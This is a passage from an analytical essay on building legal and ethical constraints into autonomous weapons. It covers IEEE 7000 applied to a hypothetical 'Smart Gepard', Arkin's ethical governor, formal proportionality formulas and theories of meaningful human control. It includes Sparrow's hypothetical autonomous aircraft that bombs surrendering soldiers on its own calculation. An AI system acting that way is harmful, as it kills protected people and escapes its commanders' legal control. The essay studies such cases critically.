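The method allows organisations to conclude that a system should not be built. Spiekermann and Winkler require them to actively consider this on ethical grounds, and expect some to give up profitable products. But leaders make the decision, and they usually want the product. The start-up's chief executive heard the warning about competition among doctors a year into the project, did not want to accept it, and lost another year in talks with the associations. Spiekermann and Winkler conclude that managers are less willing to change course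 once they have fixed a system's purpose. A defence contractor may have fixed it by the day it receives the order.

### Requirements, risks and the register

In the third process, the team turns each value quality into one or more "ethical value requirements", which can be technical or organisational. For example, a shop that promises helpfulness through an app also has to hire enough staff to answer the calls. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend giving each requirement a minimum threshold so that somebody can later test whether the system meets it. Umbrello's worked example lacks such thresholds.

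The fourth process is risk-based design. For each requirement, engineers identify what could prevent the system from meeting it and choose a "control" against that threat. They can do this fairly quickly for an ordinary requirement. If failure is likely to harm somebody's life or health, they must estimate the damage, examine how realistic each threat is, choose controls strong enough to counter it, and document the remaining risk. Nearly every important requirement for a weapon would need this more rigorous analysis.

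Transparency management, the last process, runs alongside the others. The team keeps a value register that links each core value to its qualities, requirements and controls in a numbered chain. Spiekermann and Winkler want the register to show who took part and where they disagreed. Executives sign the priorities, and engineers endorse the level of risk they have accepted.

### "Innere Führung" and a tank without a crew

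*How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023) uses IEEE 7000 to derive requirements for a German weapon. It reports that the members of the standards body only narrowly agreed that the standard should apply to defence systems.

"Innere Führung", literally "inner leadership", is the leadership philosophy and moral code of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. It regards soldiers as "citizens in uniform" and holds that the constitution binds them in war as well as in peace. They must judge the morality and legality of orders for themselves and may not follow an order that violates the constitution's principles. Commanders set the goal and leave subordinates some freedom in how to reach it.

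The code depends heavily on conscience, which makes it an unusual source of requirements for a machine. Hofstetter and Verbovszky accept that software has no conscience and cannot act freely, and they insist that the person who uses it remains responsible. The aim is therefore to build a system that soldiers can use while still living up to the code.

They draw on interviews with ten officers in 2022 that they describe as non-representative. In their guiding question, they asked for help so that a "morally good Smart Comrade" would emerge, one that the Bundeswehr would use willingly and that would establish technology leadership. This wording assumes that somebody will build the system. All ten officers supported using AI and thought that the military leader who uses it should answer for it. In return, they wanted thorough training, quality assurance and the freedom to decide whether to use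 it.

The officers agreed much less about values. One general remarked that some people would call it ethical "when we win and they lose". Hofstetter (2022) notes in the German original, *Wie KI Innere Führung lernt*, that such interviews often converge on the same terms after ten or twelve people, but that these did not. Hofstetter attributes this to a lack of objective moral standards and to imprecise language. But the officers may simply disagree, and a value lead who sorts their answers into clusters would then be settling the disagreement for them.

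As an example, Hofstetter and Verbovszky imagine a "Smart Gepard", a version of the decommissioned Gepard anti-aircraft tank in which AI replaces the crew of three. They point out that its stakeholders depend on the context. A demonstrator might interest only auditors, parliament, procurement agencies and researchers, while one fighting in Ukraine would also concern civilians and opposing governments. The interviews covered only officers.

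The core value is human dignity. The officers connected it with mercy, the duty to assist, the ability to discriminate, the protection of tank crews and the ability to make decisions. Hofstetter and Verbovszky then suppose that a stakeholder wants a human to authorise fire, and follow that wish down to the software:

| Step | Smart Gepard |
|---|---|
| Core value | Human dignity |
| Value quality | A human authorises fire |
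| Ethical value requirements | The system displays the probability that the target is a legitimate adversary ("98.9 percent") and a countdown of the seconds in which firing would still be useful; the operator presses a button to hand the engagement over to the AI |
| Possible system requirements | The countdown is also correct on data that the developers did not use to build it; the developers publish the test data |

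Engineers could test the countdown, but it is only weakly connected to dignity. It shows operators how much time they have but doesn't help them decide whether to fire, and it may hurry them. A requirement more closely tied to dignity would be that operators in trials reject a given share of wrongly identified targets before the time runs out.

The probability matters more and is harder to check. If the figure is accurate, about 11 in every 1,000 targets that the system rates at 98.9 per cent will not be legitimate. To confirm this, testers would have to know the true status of each target, which a sensor often cannot reveal. Hofstetter and Verbovszky regard an error here as too serious for the ordinary ranking of risks and call for a separate technology assessment. They do not say how high the probability must be for the operator to be allowed to fire. One of the officers came closer to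 a usable requirement by asking how often the AI must reach the right result in a given scenario, and with what probability of error.

The study also leaves open when the human must authorise fire. If an operator approves each target, the Smart Gepard is no longer an autonomous weapon system in the ICRC's sense. But Hofstetter and Verbovszky argue elsewhere in the study that the commander who deploys such a system has already made the decision, and that only its effect comes later. On that view, pressing the button hours before the first aircraft appears might be enough, so engineers could derive two very different weapons from the same value.

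Another difficulty is that the Smart Gepard tank is a conversion of an old vehicle. Spiekermann and Winkler believe that organisations on the high-risk path need to build their system from scratch, because it is hard to integrate older parts that engineers designed without the same attention to risk.

Hofstetter and Verbovszky report no prototype or trial of the display. Both have professional ties to the field. Hofstetter founded and co-manages 21strategies, the company the study cites for its interview records, and is the value lead for GhostPlay, a defence AI project with Bundeswehr funding. Verbovszky is a research fellow at GhostPlay's observatory, which published the study, and previously worked for defence companies. The study discloses these ties, but its enthusiasm for the standard and for the new profession of value lead is not disinterested.

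Others in defence have taken an interest in the standard. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Value-based Engineering with ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000* (2023) presented the method to a forum on Europe's planned combat aircraft system, FCAS. IEEE AESS's lecture announcement *AI for Aerospace and Electronic Systems* also connects the standard with future European air combat, and NATO lists it in an architecture catalogue. In March 2026 IEEE still showed the standard as active, with no revision under way. These talks and catalogue entries do not show that anyone has built and tested a weapon using the method.

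### What an auditor can check

The two methods differ most in what they leave behind for an outsider to inspect.

| | Value sensitive design | Value-based engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Who ranks the values | No fixed rule; designers typically try to balance competing values | Top managers, after hearing stakeholders and applying set criteria |
| How the team records requirements | In a form it chooses, such as Umbrello's values hierarchy | In a register that links each requirement to a value |
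| What an auditor can check | Whatever the team has documented | Whether the team completed each process, who approved the priorities, and whether the system meets the recorded thresholds |

An auditor could find the Smart Gepard's register complete and fully signed and still not know whether the weapon would fire on an airliner. Hofstetter and Verbovszky describe the standard's process and documents as a way to demonstrate "full conformity of technology to applicable law". This contradicts the notice at the front of the standard, which states that following an IEEE standard "does not constitute compliance to any applicable regulatory requirements". The notice is general legal wording, but the body of the standard also states that using it cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who use it.

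Spiekermann and Winkler concede that it is hard to prove a finished system has achieved its values. They suggest judging the engineers' effort instead, for example by counting how many core values the design addresses, and they call the register "objective proof" of the intention to do good. This might be a fair way to judge an engineer's diligence, but it is a poor way to judge a weapon, because a team can address all 14 of its core values and still set the firing threshold too low.

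Spiekermann and Winkler argue more convincingly that records help investigators trace a decision. After Volkswagen installed misleading emissions software in its cars, it took months to work out who had made the decision, when and why. With a signed register, investigators would have known where to begin. Signing may also make people more careful, and Spiekermann and Winkler see nobody being willing to sign for a decision as a good reason to reconsider it. The standard also lets organisations show their choices to users, auditors and government agencies. A state lawyer reviewing the Smart Gepard could then ask why the team accepted 98.9 per cent, and who agreed to it.

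Any challenge to whether a weapon upholds its stated values will probably have to come from inside the state. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend publishing the statement of values, but outsiders cannot test a promise to respect human dignity without the thresholds and test data. An armed force has good reason to keep those secret, because they would also show an enemy what the weapon fails to recognise.

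## Writing the laws of armed conflict into the weapon's software

A team that has recorded all its thresholds still relies on people to apply the law when the weapon is in use. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology built the best-known software meant to automate part of this task in the weapon itself, with funding from the US Army Research Office. Umbrello's early work relied on Arkin's claims.

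### Arkin's case for machines over soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin (2010) expects machines to behave better than people in war, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so when it is unsure what it is looking at, it can wait, even if waiting gets it destroyed. It feels no anger or fear. It may have better sensors than a soldier and combine information from more sources in the same time. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin adds that a robot in a mixed team could report crimes by the soldiers beside it, and that its presence alone might restrain them.

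Arkin cites a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office, based on a survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, as evidence about soldiers' conduct. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Seventeen per cent thought that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Respondents with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

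The survey supports what Arkin says about anger, but it is weak evidence that robots would follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. An armed drone would not kick a detainee in any case, and the survey does not measure the mistakes a drone would make, such as taking a civilian truck for a troop carrier. Some of the causes of war crimes on Arkin's own list, including unclear orders and pressure for a high body count, come from commanders, who would also give the robot its orders. Arkin thought it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed, and he listed distinguishing combatants from non-combatants among the unsolved problems.

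Soldiers' feelings also sometimes restrain them. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells Scharre's story from Afghanistan, in which a little girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The team did not shoot her, though a weapon programmed to attack lawful targets might have. Arkin could answer that the law permits attacks but rarely requires them, so a programmer could add a rule that spares children. However, someone would have to foresee the need for that rule.

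### The ethical governor

Arkin's "ethical governor" is named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that selects the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. Whenever that software selects a lethal action, the governor allows it, changes how the robot carries it out, or stops it.

The software works from constraints that people write beforehand. Each constraint is a prohibition or an obligation drawn from the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and has a logical form that a computer can evaluate. For example, one prohibition applies if "the target has been identified" and "the target is close to a cultural landmark" are both true. Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. Rules of engagement are stored in short-term memory for a single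 mission.

During the mission, the robot's perception software labels each object, for example as a combatant or a non-combatant, and attaches a certainty score, which has to reach a threshold set before the mission. The governor combines the labels with maps and other intelligence into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone", and recalculates them each time the robot proposes an action.

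The governor next checks whether the robot has permission to fire. If any prohibition applies, the robot holds fire. If none does, the law allows the attack, but the robot still holds fire unless the mission's orders require it through an obligation such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".

The governor then estimates collateral damage. It starts with the most effective weapon on board and searches for the release position that would do the least harm. It compares the result with a table of how much damage each target is worth. For the prototype, Arkin's team made up these values:

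| Military necessity of the target | Highest collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the estimate is too high, the governor tries the next most effective weapon. If no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

This procedure departs from the law in two places. The table's top category, "High", has no upper limit, so the table forbids nothing for the most important targets. Additional Protocol I makes no exception to proportionality for valuable targets. The search also stops at the first weapon that passes, so the governor may pick a large bomb even when a small missile would do the job and kill fewer people. The duty to take precautions rules out that choice. A programmer could easily make the governor compare all the weapons, but adding an upper limit to the table would require someone to decide the maximum acceptable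 number of deaths.

### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated autonomous aircraft armed with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound guided bombs. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside its kill zone, and its control software proposed to attack them. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark.

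In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The convoy rated 2 out of 5 for military necessity. The governor rejected release positions from which a bomb would have damaged the hospital or the apartments, and found one that spared both. The strike might still kill the people in the taxi, which the governor allowed as limited collateral damage.

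The scenarios show that software can apply rules to facts it already has. In both, the simulated aircraft had identified the enemy with confidence. The team called accurate target recognition in war a major assumption of the research, and had not yet settled how the governor should weigh additional evidence about a doubtful target. The cemetery rule also required a programmer to choose a distance, because the law protects cultural property from attack but does not specify how near to it a lawful target may stand.

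A high certainty score may not justify firing. Devitt describes a drone that normally confirms a target through its own image recognition, a human operator and separate intelligence. If an enemy cuts its communications, the drone may have to withdraw even though its image recognition gives the same score as before, because it has lost the checks that justified relying on that score.

Arkin's team also designed a "responsibility advisor", which requires the operator or commander to accept responsibility explicitly before the mission and handles any later override of the governor. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would go to military lawyers for review afterwards, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. He had submitted the project to the Defense Department and received little or no feedback, although it kept talking to him.

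### Looking for rules that collide

A real weapon would need far more constraints than Arkin's simulated aircraft, and some of them might contradict each other. Software engineers have developed ways to find such conflicts before anyone builds the system. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) expresses norms as rules of the form "when this happens, then do that, unless...", with deadlines where necessary. The rules are close enough to ordinary language for lawyers and doctors to read, and a program searches for situations in which following one rule would break another.

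Silva Junior and colleagues' case study is a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. The program found that if the patient switched to partial monitoring during an outdoor session, one rule would require the system to stop and another would require it to continue, leaving the controller stuck. On a ship's gun, the same kind of check could compare "when a missile approaches, fire within five seconds" with "when an airliner is in the line of fire, do not fire", and warn the designers that both can apply at once. But the researchers have not applied their method to weapons, and people would still have to decide which rule takes priority.

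They distinguish "hard ethics", such as safety, which nobody may negotiate away, from "soft ethics", such as privacy, which stakeholders can trade off within limits. The ban on attacking civilians clearly belongs with hard ethics. Proportionality fits neither category well, because it binds everyone but is itself a trade-off.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI agents, including autonomous weapons, as legal objects, each tied to an identified person or organisation. Software would check each agent's actions in real time against machine-readable legal instruments, and the responsible party could revoke the agent's authority. For armed forces, the mission plan would be one of these instruments. This would help investigators establish who had authorised a strike. The paper lists the architecture's formal specification and empirical validation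 among the questions still open.

### Proportionality as a formula

Whether an attack breaks a rule against bombing hospitals is a yes-or-no question, but proportionality requires comparing amounts. A group in the Netherlands has worked out what a computer would need to make that comparison. The two main versions of their proposal are *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) and *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023). The group took the procedure NATO and US commanders use to choose targets and weapons, identified the legal tests in it, and gave each test its own module in a hypothetical system.

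In the model, a "decision" is a combination of target, weapon and means of delivery. The cognitive part of the system lists the available decisions, removes those aimed directly at protected people or objects, predicts the results of the rest and scores them. It may use neural networks, which are hard to inspect. The reasoning part applies the legal tests as explicit formulas, so that an investigator can later see which tests an attack passed. With *IH* for incidental harm to civilians and *MA* for military advantage, the main tests are:

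- Choice of target (Article 57(3)): if two targets offer a similar *MA*, take the one with the lower *IH*.
- Proportionality: a decision is lawful only if *IH* / *MA* ≤ *p*, where *p* is the point beyond which harm becomes excessive.
- Minimisation: take the decision with the lowest *IH* / *MA*.

Other modules check each decision against weapons treaties and the commander's minimum goals. The system ranks the decisions that pass every test by military advantage, and if none passes, it does not attack.

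Harm and advantage both lie in the future, so the 2023 version uses expected values. For each decision *d* in a situation *s*, the system lists the possible results *r*, drops those whose probability is no higher than a threshold *t*, and adds up the rest:

expected value = Σ *P*(*r* | *s*, *d*) × *v*(*r*)

Here *v*(*r*) is the score a result gets on one value, such as military advantage or the welfare of civilians. If the score counts deaths, a 20 per cent chance of killing one civilian comes to 0.2 expected deaths, and so does a 1 per cent chance of killing 20. The formula treats the two attacks alike, though many commanders would not. If *t* is 5 per cent, the system leaves the 1 per cent chance of 20 deaths out of the calculation and rates the second attack as harmless.

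The model handles uncertainty about the target itself differently, by assuming that a filter has already separated lawful from unlawful targets. Arkin's governor similarly has a fixed certainty threshold. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions of the law also tend to treat certainty as a single threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough". A later position paper from the Dutch project, *Values, Proportionality, and Uncertainty in Military Autonomous Devices* (2024), addresses how to combine the uncertainty of an attack with the evaluation of its results.

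Writing the rules as formulas lets outsiders find mistakes in them. In the 2023 version, the proportionality test approves a decision when its military advantage is *low* enough relative to civilian welfare, so a more valuable target could make a lawful attack unlawful. This must be a slip, since the 2022 version has it the right way round. The minimisation test also gives the wrong result if a programmer follows it literally. A shot that would achieve almost nothing and harm nobody has a ratio of zero, so it ranks above every other option. It then fails the test of the commander's goals, and the system does not attack, even if a lawful attack was available. This error is on the side of restraint, and checking the goals first would remove it.

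*Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022) reports an experimental verification of the group's formal model. Zurek and colleagues think the main difficulty, both technical and moral, is the function that scores each outcome. Designers could write it as a formula based on the weapon and the numbers of people nearby, or people could score many imagined outcomes and a learning algorithm could be trained to predict the scores they would give.

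### Two ways to attack

Suppose a weapon can attack either of two lawful targets, A and B. Attacking A would bring a military advantage of 10 and cause 1 expected civilian death, while attacking B would bring an advantage of 6 and cause 0.2 expected deaths. A simple way to compare them is to subtract a weight *w* from the advantage for each expected death. A then scores 10 − *w* and B scores 6 − 0.2*w*, so A scores higher when *w* is below 5 and B scores higher when it is above 5.

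| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | 10 | 6 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 1 | 0.2 |
| Score if *w* = 2 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Score if *w* = 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Expected deaths per point of advantage | 0.1 | 0.033 |

The minimisation test of Kwik and colleagues divides rather than subtracts. It selects B for any *w*, because the weight multiplies both ratios equally. A programmer who subtracts instead changes the outcome whenever *w* is below 5. The ratio also requires a value for *p*. At 0.05 deaths per point of advantage, A is unlawful, and at 0.2, both attacks are lawful.

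The scale used to score advantage also matters. If staff officers score targets out of 100 instead of 10, the change comes at *w* = 50, which is harmless as long as everyone knows the scale has changed. But if they add 10 points to every target, A's ratio falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the attack becomes lawful at *p* = 0.05, although the situation itself is the same. Dividing by advantage makes sense only if zero means no advantage at all and 10 means exactly twice as much as 5, which seems hard to establish for a bridge or a hill.

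The law supplies none of these numbers. The London think tank Chatham House (2018) explains that whoever assesses proportionality must give the expected harm "a value or weight" and balance it against the military advantage. But The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the law has no objective standard for what is excessive. Using the same weight for every death may also be wrong. Provost and Wijenayake (2024) argue in *Collateral kids* that harm to a child must count for more than harm to an adult. A figure for deaths alone is incomplete, because Chatham House includes disease among the injuries to count and sees no reason in principle to leave out mental harm.

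Somebody therefore has to choose *w*, whether a government, a commander or a programmer. If designers train the scoring function on people's labels, the labels will imply some *w*, possibly one that nobody wrote down or agreed to.

### Whether "excessive" can be a number

Many lawyers would object to writing the law into software at all. According to the ICRC's commentary, as The Practical Guide reports it, the rule is meant to make armed forces determine the limit in each situation. HCSS, a research institute in The Hague, argues in a 2025 policy note that systems relying on numbers undermine the human, language-based reasoning the rule depends on. The note is about software that advises commanders, and its argument applies more strongly to a weapon that acts alone.

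*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) identifies three reasons why it is hard for a machine to follow the laws of war: the rules are of many different kinds, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about everything at once. Suppose the enemy's generals are meeting in a hotel. A commander who learns that they are there to discuss a ceasefire may see much less advantage in killing them, but a program whose list of values omits ceasefires would still attack.

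The usual reply is that human commanders don't meet this standard either, so the fair comparison is between the machine and the soldier. *Beyond the Ban* (Trabucco and Heller, 2022) frames the question this way. Zurek and colleagues point out that a commander probably could not explain the exact weight given to each additional adjutant killed or waiter injured. The law accepts this if a reasonable commander could make the same judgement. Armed forces already use software to estimate collateral damage. US military practice also includes a "non-combatant casualty value", a threshold for acceptable civilian harm, which *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) borrows to test the military decisions of language models. Jason Wright, who served as a military legal adviser in Iraq, analysed US practice to give lawyers a clearer idea of what counts as excessive.

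The reply does show that using numbers is not in itself a reason to rule a machine out. But people and machines can use the same number differently. US commanders have used casualty thresholds to decide which strikes need approval from someone more senior, so a high estimate brought more people into the decision. In an autonomous weapon, the estimate would determine whether to strike, and nobody would review it first. A mistaken *p* would also affect more strikes than one officer's bad judgement, because every copy of the weapon would use it.

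On the other hand, lawyers can read *p* before a war starts and object to it, which they cannot do with an officer's intuition. Boogaard (2019) argues in *Determining Excessiveness and a Plea for Tilting the Balance Towards Humanity* that assessments should lean further towards protecting civilians. A state that agreed could lower *p* across its whole arsenal in one software update. This uniformity could also affect the law. Vestner argues in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that military use of AI makes the law of targeting more mechanical and more objective. A value of *p* that programmers chose for convenience might then be treated as the legal standard.

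Designers can avoid some of this by giving the software a smaller job. Zurek and colleagues allow a commander to carry out every other test and delegate only the task of minimising harm. For instance, a drone could pick the release point for an attack that someone has already judged proportionate. If all the release points would destroy the target equally well, the one with the fewest expected deaths is best for any positive *w*. The drone still needs a good estimate of who is nearby, but it no longer needs a value for their lives.

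## Human control shared between designers and the military organisation

When a person judges a strike proportionate and a drone then chooses the release point, people and software share the decisions in the attack. The demand for meaningful human control concerns how much of this decision-making must stay with people.

### Why pressing a button is not enough

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews. From 2013 the group published papers calling for such control over individual attacks. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, and the political scientist Heather Roff developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for a 2016 UN meeting of experts. The paper starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable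 for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that somebody who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense.

An operator who presses a button whenever a red light comes on causes the strike, but would also have pressed it if the light had come on for a school bus. According to Roff and Moyes, people have more control if the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, if they have accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings, if they can intervene in time, and if somebody will have to account for the result. They do not say how much of each is enough, and they use "meaningful" mainly to mark what states still have to negotiate.

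### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons might leave nobody to blame. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and signalled clearly that they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned but has calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when an autonomous aircraft does it.

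The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, it may do things they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have left home. The commanding officer ordered the mission, and armed forces already hold officers responsible when an artillery shell lands off target. But a shell does not choose where to land, and the more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for the choice. Nobody can punish the machine itself, because it cannot suffer.

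Sparrow sees the same problem with child soldiers. A child with a rifle acts independently enough that the officer does not control what the child does, but understands too little to bear moral responsibility for it.

Sparrow argues that a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death, because an army that kills without accepting this requirement treats its enemies like vermin. If nobody can be held responsible for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes, using it is wrong. If armed forces simply made the commanding officer responsible, they would risk punishing the officer for something outside the officer's control.

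The argument depends on what "choosing" means. Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons still resemble long-range weapons that can go astray, and he leaves the kind of choice that would make a weapon different "somewhat mysterious". If a drone with a fixed image classifier mistakes a truck for a troop carrier, it has not chosen the truck in any sense that should excuse an officer who knew the classifier's error rate and the traffic on the road. The officer is harder to blame if the drone has learned something in the field that nobody has tested.

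Criminal law leaves a similar gap. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that commanders and operators would be directly liable only in the rare cases where they intended to use the weapon to commit a crime and were able to do so. It adds that programmers and manufacturers might not foresee the crime. States could change the law to convict them, but that would raise Sparrow's worry again about punishing people for what they could not control.

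### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) reply in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that people can remain responsible for highly autonomous systems if the systems and the institutions around them meet two conditions. They adapt John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The mechanism does not respond to reasons in a person whose agoraphobia stops them from going out to help somebody in trouble in the street, even though they know they should. A brainwashed person acts from a mechanism that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act.

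The tracking condition requires a system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices stand between a person and the effect. To do so, it must also respond to the facts. For example, it must correctly detect whether there are children at the target, and behave differently if this changes somebody's reasons for attacking. Correct answers alone do not show that a system meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told wolves from huskies without error, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

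The tracing condition is that at least one person who designs or uses the system must meet both of these requirements:

- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- The person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

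The idea of tracing comes from cases such as drunk driving. The driver may be incapable of controlling the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

An anti-personnel mine can meet the tracing condition but fail the tracking condition. Suppose an officer lays mines to stop enemy infantry and wants to spare everyone else. The officer knows exactly what a mine does and who will be blamed, but tracking fails because the mine will explode under a farmer as well as a soldier.

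A ship's gun could behave as its crew would want and still fail the tracing condition. Suppose it fires at missiles and holds fire for airliners in every situation the ship could meet. Its programmers know its limits but assume that the captain answers for its use. The captain accepts that responsibility but overestimates what the gun can do. Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the gun and accepts responsibility for its use, and here nobody does both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and commanders, and conclude that it creates a responsibility gap.

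On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a weapon can be under meaningful human control and still be used to commit a war crime. In one of their cases, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They count both of their conditions for control as met, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons and the commander is clearly culpable. The same weapon would fail the tracking condition if the relevant reasons were those behind Additional Protocol I. They accept that people may disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and they do not regard meaningful human control as sufficient to make a system morally good.

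Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also doubted that the robots and commanders of 2018 would pass the test. Robots could not reliably tell civilians who had joined an armed resistance from other civilians. Before using a robot, a general would have to consider its accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could take it over and how well its operators were trained. Some lawyers think that following NATO's targeting procedures is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon without ensuring that they do.

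### From conditions to system properties

The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* calls the operator a "latecomer", who can control only what the design allows. Several researchers have therefore tried to turn tracking and tracing into something engineers can build. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio began with the tracking condition, applying it to cars that switch between a human driver and an autopilot. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to remove an ambiguity in the framework so that designers can apply it more easily.

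Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties:

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", meaning the situations in which it both can and ought to operate, and the AI stays within it.
- The people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
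- Explicit links connect the AI's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The paper uses a hammer to explain the difference between what a tool can do and what it ought to do: a hammer can injure a person but ought only to drive nails. Its worked examples are automated cars and software that screens job applicants. For a weapon, a moral operational design domain would at least make the designers write down where the weapon may operate. A drone that is acceptable in an empty desert would then need some way to detect that it had strayed over a busy road. The property about responsibility would be a reason not to blame an operator who had two seconds to veto a strike.

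### An air strike in the rain

Merel Ekelhof, who studied military targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, started from how militaries use weapons now. Much of the debate assumes that people control these weapons. She tests this assumption against a routine mission in a post on the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), and later published the argument in a journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (Ekelhof, 2019). In the mission, an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain, using GPS-guided bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates.

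Before the mission, the pilot receives a package containing a description of the compound, its coordinates, a collateral damage estimate, a recommended mix of weapons, the desired point of impact and a weather forecast. The estimated collateral damage is low as long as the crew uses the prescribed methods of limiting it. The mission then follows the six steps of the targeting cycle.

| Step | What the pilot does | What others, or the machine, do |
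|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound | Staff have supplied the coordinates |
| Fix | Typically does not confirm the target by eye | Staff validated the target before take-off, and the aircraft's systems do the rest |
| Track | Keeps flying, since the compound does not move | Little remains to be done |
| Target | Loads the coordinates and the course, angle and velocity of impact | Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already vetted the target |
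| Engage | Presses the release switch | A computer suggests the moment, and the bombs guide themselves |
| Assess | Reports what little is visible | Others may have to gather more evidence |

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask permission before releasing the bombs.

In this ordinary strike, the pilot presses a switch on a computer's cue and cannot see the target, but knows what it is and what the bombs will do to it. Looking only at the cockpit, one could argue either way about whether the strike is under meaningful human control. Ekelhof thinks this may be the wrong question, because people made the legal judgments earlier, at the operational level, where staff plan and coordinate missions. She would ask instead how the military organisation as a whole keeps control over critical targeting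 decisions, and she describes that control as "distributed".

### Umbrello's two levels

*Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons* (Umbrello, 2021) combines Ekelhof's account with tracking and tracing. Umbrello calls military planning the operational level and the two philosophical conditions the design level, and argues that each needs the other. Planners who do not understand a weapon may choose it for the wrong mission, and a badly designed weapon may depart from even a careful plan. Designers cannot make a weapon respond to the planners' reasons without knowing those reasons. Umbrello therefore wants mission planners to join the design teams, which would give them a say in requirements such as the manual override.

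Umbrello uses a five-level scale of autonomy by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey. At level 1, a person selects the target and starts the attack, and at level 5 a program does both. Umbrello argues that even a level 5 weapon carries out a plan that people made beforehand, so its autonomy is not "full" in the sense that critics fear. In Umbrello's view, full technical autonomy is not in itself a problem if strict conditions are met by both the designers and the military organisation. It could even increase human control, if the weapon responds very well to the reasons of the people in charge. Umbrello does not recommend building such weapons.

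Umbrello considers replacing pilots in missions like Ekelhof's example apparently benign, because the pilot decides so little. This is probably right about the strike on the compound, but an uncrewed aircraft that bombed the same coordinates would not be an autonomous weapon system, because people would still have selected the target. An autonomous weapon takes over part of the staff's work as well as the pilot's. The example therefore shows that people other than the pilot can exercise control, but it offers little evidence about a weapon that selects targets.

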